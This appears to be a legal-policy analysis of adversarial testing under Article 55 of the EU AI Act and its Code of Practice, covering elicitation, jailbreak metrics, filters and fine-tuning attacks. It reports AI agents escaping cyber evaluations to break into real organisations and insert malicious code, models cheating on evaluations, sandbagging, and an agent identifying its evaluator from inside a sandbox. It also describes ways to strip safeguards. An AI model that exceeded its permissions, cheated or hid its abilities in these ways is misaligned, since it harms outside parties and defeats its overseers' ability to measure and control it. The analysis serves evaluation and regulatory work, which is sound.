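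Measure 3.2 requires at least the state of the art, so a signatory can't defend its tests by showing that its competitors do the same. If all the large developers use the same collection of old jailbreaks, while university researchers have published new ones that work on every leading model, the shared collection is at most best practice, not the state of the art. The Code's recitals accept a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk, and a failed attack with old tools seldom rules it out.

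The glossary applies to the Code, not the Act, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue for a less demanding meaning of "state of the art". The term can also mean the best methods in established use, which is close to what the Code calls best practice. The Act also requires standardised protocols, which lends this argument some support because the newest attacks rarely come with a standard protocol.

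White & Case also pointed out that the state of the art keeps changing, that providers in effect decide for themselves what it is, and that a regulator may later judge them with hindsight. A provider that tested with the best attacks known in March could face an investigator in November who knows of better ones. It would be unfair to judge the March test by November's methods, but the duty lasts as long as the model does, so the provider may well have to test again. Under the Code, a material improvement in evaluation methods can be grounds for updating the Model Report, the signatory's report to the AI Office on a model's risks.

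### Standardising an open-ended attack

"Standardised" and "state of the art" are in tension because standards bodies write down what a field has agreed on, while the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, ahead of what providers have accepted. Adversarial testing adds to the tension because it involves improvisation, which is hard to standardise.

One solution is to standardise how testers conduct and score attacks, but leave the choice of attacks open. The Act's wording allows this, since it calls for standardised protocols and tools but not standardised attacks.

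Rehse and colleagues complained that developers lacked a standard approach to red teaming, even for models of the same type. They also found that exercises typically had no clear goal, which made it hard to know when a model had been tested enough. They proposed that red teaming should measure how difficult it is to make a model misbehave in a particular context of use, since invented facts, for example, are harmless in a novel but unwanted in political news. Testers would measure difficulty by the effort required, such as money or skill.

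Suppose 50 testers have one day each to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and two (4%) succeed. Another 50 of similar skill have a month each, and 20 (40%) succeed. A second developer could run the same exercise on its own model with different attacks, and a regulator could compare the results. The exercise would end when the agreed time ran out, which gives the provider a stopping point that Article 55 does not supply.

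Effort is a rough measure, because one skilled tester may quickly find what many others miss over a much longer time. A success rate also doesn't show how much risk is acceptable. A rate of 4% may be tolerable for a chatbot that occasionally swears, but even one success could be too many for a chatbot that gives working instructions for a biological weapon. The ZEW researchers accept that no test can completely rule out unwanted behaviour, and they compare the process to product testing, which reduces risks to a level that society accepts.

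The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued that precise standards are difficult to write for a technology as new and complex as AI, and for harms that aren't physical, such as discrimination. It treated general-purpose systems as a separate challenge.

### European standards

The European standards now in preparation don't address adversarial testing under Article 55. According to the European Commission, they cover the requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management, data quality, robustness and cybersecurity. In *Standard Setting*, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) also say the Commission's request for standards concerns the Act's high-risk provisions.

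Even this work is running late. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards organisations responsible, set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They adopted a standard on quality management on 12 July 2026, which applies from 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), was still a draft in May, when they circulated it to their members for comment.

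Without a European standard, no provider can currently claim a presumption of conformity for its adversarial testing, whether or not it has signed the Code. Under Article 55(2), a provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets this presumption, so the authorities would have to prove that it broke the law. White & Case wrote that codes of practice create the same presumption, but the Commission's FAQ describes it as unique to harmonised standards. The Act supports the Commission's reading, because Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code only to demonstrate compliance.

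### The ISO/IEC project on red teaming

The work closest to the subject is an international project on AI red teaming, TS 42119-7. ISO/IEC, the joint programme of two global standards bodies, registered it on 15 April 2025. The planned document will give guidance on red-teaming assessments of any type of AI system. It will cover definitions, the choice of objectives and lines of attack, methods for planning and carrying out the exercise, and procedures for reporting findings.

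In the latest available listing, from late August 2026, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page on the project, still gave it the early-stage prefix AWI, for "approved work item", sixteen months after registration. ISO/IEC reports that a working group has prepared a draft of a related part, TS 42119-8, which covers the quality of systems that generate text from prompts. That part uses red teaming as one of its methods and builds on the unfinished TS 42119-7. The general part on testing AI systems, already published as ISO/IEC (2025), adapts an existing series of software-testing standards to AI.

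A finished TS 42119-7 would help a provider plan its tests, but it would not define the statutory term. It covers only red teaming, and it addresses AI systems rather than models. It would not bring a presumption of conformity either. European bodies can adopt an international standard as their own, but the Commission has already declined to rely on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, because its aims and definitions differ from those of the Act. The Commission requested a new European standard on quality management instead.

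The ISO/IEC work may affect signatories sooner. The Code's recitals recognise that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions, and a European body doesn't have to adopt the standard first.

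## Testing what a model can do

No standard is finished yet, so a provider that wants detailed guidance on testing for dangerous abilities has to turn to the Code. A capability test examines how much harm a model could enable without safeguards. The test leaves safeguards out because they can fail, and because the provider needs to know what the model could do without them to judge how strong they need to be.

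### From a scenario to a score

The work starts with a risk scenario, a concrete account of how harm might come about. Signatories must develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. "The model might help hackers" is too vague to test, but a scenario could describe five criminals with ordinary computing skills who use the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. Evaluators can turn that into tasks, such as finding a flaw in an outdated records program, and drop any that such criminals could manage without help.

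The evaluators then choose which version of the model to test. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, they should have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. A helpful-only version has no refusal training, or no longer shows its effects, so it attempts whatever the user asks. Under the Code's glossary, "model" in risk assessment generally covers the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. These provisions fill a gap for signatories, because Article 55 doesn't specify a version.

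A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluators add tools. For the hospital scenario, it would need at least a terminal for running commands. It would also need scaffolding, software that feeds each command's results back to the model, stores its notes and prompts it to continue. The evaluators set a limit on computing time, often counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

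The next step is elicitation, the technical work of bringing out everything the model can do. Evaluators read the model's failed attempts, rewrite unclear instructions, repair tools and perhaps train the model further on similar tasks.

Scoring is easy if the model has to retrieve a hidden password, because it either does so or doesn't. Written answers about biology need a marking scheme. In both cases someone should read the transcripts, because the score can be too high if the model cheats, for example by looking up a solution online, or too low if a software fault ends the run early. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

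Finally, the evaluators compare the score with what people can do. According to the Korean news outlet Digital Today, AISI estimated that a human expert might need about 12 hours for a task that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved in under 11 minutes. Experts are a good baseline if the worry is that a model could replace them, but if the worry is that it could turn amateurs into competent attackers, the evaluators should compare amateurs who use the model with amateurs who have only a search engine.

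### Appendix 3.2 of the Code

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their techniques must minimise the risk that a test understates the model's abilities and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators. Their elicitation must also at least match the skill of the relevant misuse actors and the context in which signatories expect people to use the model.

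Tests often understate a model's abilities because the evaluators stop too soon. In April 2026, AISI evaluated several models on simulated cyberattacks and found that they kept making progress as it raised their token limits, up to 100 million. AISI later showed that raising such limits also changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A failed run may therefore mean either that the model can't do the task or that the limit was too low.

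No budget removes this doubt completely, so the Code requires a safety margin. Signatories sort models into risk tiers, levels of capability that call for particular safeguards. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation. If a tier begins at 50 solved tasks and a model solves 47, the signatory can't simply treat the model as below the tier.

The requirement about deception concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The Code's definition of deception includes cases where a model detects an evaluation and then performs below its ability. Such a model might solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, and its results would look just like a weaker model's.

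Models can pick up clues about where they are. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent it had placed in a sandbox identified the institute by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. The agent therefore had some of the information it would need to recognise a test, but this doesn't show that it would have underperformed.

Evaluators can look for sandbagging by training the model on a few worked solutions and checking whether its score jumps. They can also read its reasoning for mentions of a test, or compare its scores in settings that look more and less like an evaluation. None of these checks is conclusive. For example, a model's score may rise because it learned from the solutions, not because it had been holding back. AISI published a comparison of ten detection methods in December 2025, which signatories can consult when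 choosing among them.

The rule on misuse actors adds a second minimum to the state-of-the-art requirement. A signatory must use state-of-the-art techniques even if a scenario involves only amateurs. If the scenario involves a foreign intelligence service with better techniques than any in the published research, the signatory must match those too. This standard is demanding and may be impossible to verify, since intelligence services don't publish their methods.

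The context of use includes integrations that the signatory plans or is considering, as well as known uses of similar models, unless the signatory can rule out similar use of its own model. Suppose a company sells its model only through a chat window but will soon let customers connect it to their own software. If customers of similar models already let those models run commands on their servers, the company should give its model a terminal during testing.

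Developers have differed widely in what they disclose about this work. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared the disclosures of eight developers against Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported measures such as added tools, scaffolding and extra computing time. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI mentioned such versions but didn't specify which tests used them. The institute found no mention of elicitation measures for the models it examined from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A company may have used such measures without disclosing them, and the Code requires signatories to describe their elicitation to the AI Office rather than to the public.

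### An invented example: 12 tasks or 61

In a hypothetical test, a provider gives its model 100 cyber tasks. The released version solves 12 because it refuses most of them. A helpful-only version with a terminal, scaffolding and plenty of time solves 61.

The score of 12 measures how much help a person gets by asking the released model directly and giving up when it refuses. It doesn't show that the model is bad at hacking. If the released version refused 80 tasks and attempted the other 20, it solved 60% of those it tried, which is about the success rate of the helpful-only version. The score also doesn't show that the safeguards are strong, because nobody tried to get around them. Measuring their strength requires a test of jailbreak resistance.

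The score of 61 shows that the model can do at least 61 of the tasks with these tools and this much time. More time might raise the score. The score doesn't mean that 61% of real attacks would succeed, because real networks have defenders and an attack usually requires many such tasks in a row.

The provider can't attribute the whole difference of 49 tasks to refusals, because it changed both the refusal training and the tools. Suppose it runs the helpful-only version again without tools, and the model solves 35 tasks. Removing the refusals then accounts for 23 of the extra tasks, and adding the tools accounts for 26. This would be useful to know before giving customers the same tools.

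To identify the risk, the provider needs the score of 61. Suppose its tier for serious cyber capability begins at 50 tasks. If it used the score of 12, it would place the model well below the tier and might conclude that strong safeguards were unnecessary. But that score is low only because of refusal training, which is itself one of the safeguards the provider might then judge unnecessary.

The 12 is still useful because Measure 7.3 requires a signatory's Model Report to compare the systemic risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited, which takes results from both conditions. The Code also expects evaluation teams to have enough engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower a capability estimate. Article 55 doesn't include these details, but a provider that submitted only the 12, whether or not it had signed the Code, would have a weak claim to have tested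 with a view to identifying systemic risks.

### Whether a capability test is adversarial

The main argument for calling this adversarial testing is that the tester takes on an attacker's resources. She starts from a scenario about criminals, gives the model the tools they would use and tries to get as much harmful help from it as they could. A helpful-only version also resembles what an attacker would have after removing the model's safeguards. A provider that supplies this version only spares the tester from removing the safeguards herself, and it would be odd if that changed whether the test legally counts as adversarial.

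An argument against treating capability testing as adversarial is that the tester may have nothing to defeat. A tester who records what a cooperative model can do is like a bank that counts the money in its vault to decide how thick the door should be. The count matters to the bank's security and would be useful to a burglar, but people would not usually call it a simulated burglary.

Cyber tasks make this harder to see because they involve an attack. In a simulated break-in, the model attacks a computer network. Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the model, and a tester doesn't become the model's adversary by having it attack something else.

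The second view is more convincing for a test that uses a ready-made helpful-only version of the model and doesn't look for deception. But a capability test can become adversarial if the tester has to remove the model's refusals herself or checks whether the model is hiding its abilities. Since Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to guard against deception, part of a good capability test may well count as adversarial. The question matters mainly to a provider that has done no other testing that could count.

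### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

OpenAI's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how close the two kinds of testing can be. In August 2025 the company was preparing to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Developers of such models had commonly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker would modify that version.

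The researchers therefore attacked the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, themselves. They imagined an adversary who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired outputs, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its scores on a general science benchmark.

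They then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden string.

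The biology results show why it matters which version is tested. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20% on those questions, but it did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it did slightly better than a helpful-only version of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one test and worse on the rest.

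The cybersecurity training slightly improved the fine-tuned model's performance on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed many failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too early.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "High" level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI released the models after this review.

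The biology work fits the idea of adversarial testing well. The researchers removed a safeguard the way an attacker would, then measured the capabilities it had blocked. The cyber work is harder to classify because the original model never refused a task in the cyber tests, so the extra training was only meant to make it more skilled. OpenAI described both the biology and cyber versions as "adversarially fine-tuned" and said it was simulating an attacker. That describes the method reasonably well, but it doesn't settle whether the cyber work would satisfy Article 55.

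The study's training dataset was fairly small and its scaffolding simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. But the researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models they used for comparison, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying only on such comparisons, because a series of releases, each a little more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

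### A simulated company network

Cyber results have changed a lot since that study. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had built it with stronger defences than its earlier networks and had not planted a way in. The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A criminal could easily afford that, so an evaluator who wants to match the resources of the relevant misuse actors has no good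 reason to spend much less.

The figures also show that a test can easily understate a model's abilities. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* put the cost of the fastest run at about $50. If cost rises roughly in line with tokens, that run used more than 20 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would probably have recorded no successes and concluded that the network was beyond the model's abilities.

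AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* includes OpenAI's response that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. This matters for how much help a customer can get from the public model, but it doesn't undermine the capability result, which concerns the model without those safeguards.

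The test had other limits that do affect the result. No security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But AISI regarded the results as a minimum and suspected that the models could do more.

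### When a test reaches real systems

Testing a model can be dangerous when it has few safeguards, good tools and instructions to break into systems. In July 2026, agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) traced the Anthropic case to a configuration error that left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

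AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

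In this case AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker, as OpenAI explained in its account of the incident. The instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI had also disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, which block misuse, to measure the model's underlying ability. Allowing internet access and disabling the classifiers were sensible ways to avoid under-elicitation, but they also removed barriers between the agents and the public.

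The Code deals with this danger only briefly. Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to consider the risks to model security when they give evaluators deeper access, and to take appropriate security measures for the evaluations. Like the Code's rule on sandboxes, this mainly guards against theft or escape of the model. Neither provision expressly requires signatories to protect other people's computers from a model under test.

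The Code and the Act still clearly support a broader duty. The Code's recitals call for its measures to be read in light of their purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. "Appropriate security measures" for a hacking test should therefore include measures to keep the hacking inside the test. Article 55(1)(b) also covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, so running a dangerous evaluation before release doesn't exempt a provider. A signatory whose model causes a serious cybersecurity breach must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that the model was involved.

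Evaluators can copy the software an agent may need into the sandbox, block all other connections and watch the runs as they happen. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring Astra for risky actions during training and evaluation and would recommend security controls to outside testers. Isolation can make a test less realistic, and a model that can't download a tool may fail a task it could otherwise do. But when AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off, both Astra models still took control of the network.

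## Testing whether safeguards hold

Unlike a capability test, a safeguard test uses the model as customers will get it, with its refusal training and filters in place. Testers try to obtain help that the model should not give, then report how often the safeguards failed, how quickly, and what resources the attacker needed.

A provider may still be able to release a model whose helpful-only version solves 61 of 100 hacking tasks if safeguards stop criminals from using that ability. The provider's evidence that they do is the safeguard test. Attacking safeguards with prompts counts as adversarial testing even under the narrowest definition.

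### What the testers measure

The simplest measure is the success rate per attempt. If testers make 2,000 attempts and 30 produce an answer that the model should have refused, the rate is 1.5%. The figure is easy to update because a program can repeat the same attempts on every new version. But it depends heavily on which attempts testers choose. Old jailbreaks will give a low rate for any model already trained to resist them.

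Testers also measure how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines this as an automatic or very simple method of rewording any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. Universality matters because someone who wants to build a weapon has many questions, and a trick that works on only one leaves the rest unanswered. If an expert's time costs €200 an hour, a jailbreak that takes seven hours to find costs €1,400, but other attackers can use it for free if the finder posts it online.

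A model may comply with a request and still give a useless answer, so testers grade the quality of its answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's study of filters on a model's inputs and outputs, listed the topics that a full answer to each question should cover. An answer had to cover a set number of them, and graders also considered its technical depth and whether it gave concrete steps. Clymer and colleagues proposed a scale from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. The comparison with the unguarded model matters because a weak model gives poor answers whether or not anyone has broken its safeguards.

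Testers also report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, because a filter that blocked every message would score perfectly on all these measures but make the model useless. The Code's recitals encourage this kind of precision, giving the example of reducing biosecurity risks without unduly harming biomedical research.

Clymer and colleagues combined time and quality in one procedure. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each member of the red team tries to get the model to answer them, working in any order. The developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent. If a tester's curve stays flat for 40 hours and then rises sharply, the tester has probably found a universal jailbreak. A slow, steady climb suggests that each request needed its own jailbreak.

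### Why stopping 99% of attempts may not be enough

A filter that stops nearly every attempt can still be likely to fail against an attacker who tries many times. Suppose it stops 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it stops 500 in a row is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt. If the filter stopped 99.99% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 500 would fall to about 4.9%.

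Real attempts aren't independent, so this calculation can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger if the attacker keeps sending nearly the same request, since a filter that recognised it the first time will probably recognise it the 500th time. It also leaves out account bans, which may end the attack long before then. But it understates the danger if the attacker learns from failures. The calculation predicts about five successes in 500 attempts, whereas someone who finds a universal jailbreak on the 100th attempt may succeed in nearly all of the remaining 400.

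An average success rate can hide whether a tester has found a repeatable way past a safeguard. Suppose 100 testers make five attempts each to get past a filter, and it stops 495 of the 500. If five testers succeeded once each, they may have been lucky. If one tester succeeded all five times, she has a method that she could use again or sell. The filter stopped 99% of attempts in both cases, so a provider should report who succeeded and how, as well as the overall rate.

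### What "sufficiently robust" means

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code has two provisions on the strength of safeguards. Measure 5.1 requires signatories to implement appropriate safeguards, taking into account how they release and distribute the model. The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Because this measure governs the safeguards themselves, it corresponds most closely to the duty to mitigate risks in Article 55(1)(b). Appendix 3.3 covers the testing of safeguards and corresponds to Article 55(1)(a).

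Measure 5.1 gives no figure for "sufficiently", such as a maximum success rate or a minimum number of hours. The safeguards' purpose under the Code is to keep systemic risks acceptable, so the same seven-hour jailbreak could be tolerable for one risk and far too easy for another.

Clymer and colleagues proposed one way to estimate risk from the hours it takes to get past a model's safeguards. Suppose an amateur would need 500 hours for a harmful project without the model and 300 hours with a version that has no safeguards, so the model saves him 200 hours. If he can get past the safeguards in 20 hours, he still saves 180, and the safeguards have hardly helped. If he needs 250 hours to get past them, he would finish sooner without the model. Their full method also estimates how much time such people are willing to spend, because even a modest delay may deter some of them.

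The weak point of this method is its inputs. The estimates of how long a project takes and how long people would persist come partly from surveys of experts, and there are few real attacks to check them against. But a provider has to state its assumptions to do the calculation, which gives the AI Office much more to question than a bare statement that experts needed seven hours.

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test safeguards at a breadth and depth that match how far their finding of acceptable risk depends on them. If a provider says that only its filter makes a model safe to release, it must test the filter thoroughly. If the filter is one of several precautions against a minor risk, a lighter test may do. In either case the signatory must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and consider:

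- whether the safeguards work as planned;
- whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them;
- how likely their effectiveness is to change.

A safeguard can fail on the first item even when nobody attacks it. For example, a filter isn't working as planned if it crashes under heavy traffic and lets 3% of messages through unchecked. The last item calls for a forecast, so a signatory can't rely for long on a single test before release. In Clymer and colleagues' procedure, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses after release, including on social media and black markets, and the developer must respond before the estimated risk passes a set limit.

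The attacker in these tests may be an AI model. A signatory concerned about loss of control may use a second model to monitor the first for sabotage, and should then test whether the first could evade the monitor. AISI published early lessons from this kind of work in July 2026, after its testers attacked the internal monitors of leading AI companies.

### How long safeguards have lasted

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 contains the best-known figures on how long experts need to break safeguards. The institute's testers tried to make two leading systems, released six months apart, answer questions about biological misuse. One expert broke the first system's safeguards in about 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

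This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, though it comes from only two systems and one team. The testers had probably become more skilled in the meantime, so the figure probably understates the improvement. AISI expected a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also warned that the comparison measured whether the models complied with the requests, not whether a novice could use the answers. Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, called attack time a "pretty rough metric" in a talk at the end of the year (Davies 2025, in *State of Jailbreaks*).

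By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A signatory therefore can't plausibly promise that its safeguards are unbreakable. "Sufficiently robust" must require less than that, or no model that needed safeguards could meet Measure 5.1.

Results for one kind of misuse are a poor guide to results for others. Davies reported that one model's safeguards withstood requests for help with biological misuse for about five hours, but other harmful requests for only about 10 minutes. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. He attributed these gaps mainly to how much each company had invested in protecting against particular requests. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder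 to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

These differences matter when reading a system card, the public report a developer issues with a new model. Davies observed that a model can look very robust in its system card, yet people soon post examples of it producing toxic text. The card and the posts may both be accurate, because the card may describe the best-protected category and the posts another one. Signatories must always assess cyber offence and harmful manipulation as well as biological risks, so they can't use a strong result in biology as evidence about the others.

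Anthropic has tested its classifiers, the filters mentioned above, at much greater length. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, January 2026) describes the second version, which the company built after thousands of hours of red teaming on the first. Red-teamers attacked the new version for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack produced answers to all eight target questions in the detail that an undefended model would have given. The refusal rate was only 0.05%, so the system didn't achieve this by blocking large numbers of users.

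That is a strong result, but the attackers had to meet a demanding criterion. An attack that produced good answers to seven of the eight questions wouldn't have counted, even though those answers might be very useful to a criminal. Anthropic was also testing its own product, but outside groups, including UK AISI and FAR.AI, attacked various versions of it too, which makes the result more credible.

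In February 2026, a month after Anthropic's study, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert effort are a poor measure of security if a program can generate the jailbreaks instead. Appendix 3.3 requires at least state-of-the-art techniques, so a signatory that tested its safeguards only with human red-teamers would now need a good reason for leaving out automated attacks.

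### Filters and account bans

Article 55(1)(a) requires adversarial testing "of the model", but many of the strongest safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers, lie outside the model. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) distinguishes system safeguards, such as filters, which prevent users from getting harmful output, from access safeguards, such as identity checks, which keep dangerous users out. The institute also recommends maintenance safeguards to keep the others effective over time.

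Signatories to the Code can't avoid testing a filter by arguing that it is a separate program that the Act doesn't require anyone to attack. Measure 5.1 lists filtering inputs and outputs as a safety mitigation, along with limiting access to vetted users, and Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to assess their mitigations. In Recital (b), Samwald and colleagues acknowledged that the chapter covers models and not AI systems. But they added that risk assessment should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture and other software around the model, because these can affect whether safeguards work.

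Recital (b) belongs to a voluntary code, so it can't extend the Act. Under Article 55 itself, it makes sense to consider the tester's goal. When she attacks a chatbot protected by a filter, she is trying to get past the filter and obtain a harmful answer that only the model can produce. This is still adversarial testing of the model, at least if some of her attempts reach it. If none do, she should repeat the test with the filter switched off.

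Testing with the filter on and off also shows how many harmful requests get past both the model and the filter, which a provider can't work out from their separate failure rates. Suppose the model on its own refuses 90% of harmful requests and the filter on its own stops 99%. Multiplying the failure rates, 10% and 1%, gives a combined rate of 0.1%, which is correct only if the two fail independently. If the requests that get past the filter also tend to get past the model, as many as 1% could get through.

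A tester could check how well account bans work by trying to open new accounts after the company has closed her old ones, without prompting the model. That is hard to describe as adversarial testing of the model. The duty to assess and mitigate risks under Article 55(1)(b) is a better basis for requiring such a test.

Bans also complicate the main test, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggested leaving the accounts open and telling testers when the system would have banned them. A separate team measures how long getting round the identity checks takes, and the developer adds that time to the tester's recorded time for each ban. If a new account takes three hours to obtain and a tester would have lost ten accounts, the developer adds 30 hours to the time her jailbreak took. The testers still lose something for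 each ban, so they have a reason to be careful, as a real attacker would.

### Models that anyone can download

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model's parameters, the provider no longer controls filters or accounts, so the user can run the model without the filter. AISI found that removing trained-in refusals also takes only basic techniques and few resources. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair a weakness for everyone, but it can't repair copies on other people's computers.

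Measure 5.1 accounts for this by referring to the model's release and distribution strategy. If a company offers a model both through its filtered website and as a download, the AI Office can learn almost nothing about the download from good test results on the website. For the downloadable version, the company should test fine-tuning attacks above all. Such attacks can matter for closed models too, because some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers.

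Testers can measure how well a safeguard resists fine-tuning by how much further training it takes to restore a harmful ability. They can measure that training in steps, each of which adjusts the model to a small batch of examples, or in volume of text. Safeguards that developers add late in training have performed poorly in published tests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that researchers had struggled to make models withstand more than a few dozen steps.

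The same study filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, so that the model would have little harmful knowledge for an attacker to recover. It trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch this way. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, far more than a few dozen steps. But these models were small compared with those Article 55 covers, and larger models might recover the knowledge faster.

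In October 2026, AISI reported that data filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Protein models differ a lot from chatbots, so this later finding doesn't refute the earlier study. But it does mean that a provider that relies on filtered data should carry out a fine-tuning attack on its own model before release.

Many open-weight models don't refuse dangerous requests reliably, even without an attack. For *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity research group SecureBio put dangerous biological queries to 52 models from 10 developers, including some released in 2026. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and the best open-weight model refused less than half of the queries. An attacker may not need a jailbreak to misuse a model with a low refusal rate, though a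 high rate wouldn't prove that a model's safeguards were robust.

An open-weight provider will therefore find it hard to argue that its safeguards make a dangerous model safe. It has a better chance of arguing that the model isn't dangerous enough to need them, as OpenAI did after fine-tuning gpt-oss to make it as harmful as possible.

### When a provider argues from low capability

Developers of closed models can also argue that their model's capabilities pose no unacceptable risk even without mitigation. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) recognises this argument as an alternative to relying on safeguards. A template for company risk policies, *safety security framework*, similarly defines an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures. If a model is clearly below that tier, its provider can accept the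 risk without relying on any safeguard.

Suppose a provider's tier for serious cyber capability begins at 50 solved tasks, and its model solves 20 with the best elicitation available. Even if every safeguard failed, an attacker would have a model that solves about 20 tasks, well below the tier. The finding of acceptable risk doesn't depend on the safeguards, so Appendix 3.3 requires little testing of them for this risk. If the model solved 61 tasks, the finding would depend heavily on the safeguards, and the provider would have to test them in depth.

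This is a sensible way to allocate effort. Spending months testing the filters of a harmless model would take skilled testers away from dangerous ones, and Recital (c) of the Code calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. It is a separate question whether Article 55 allows this approach.

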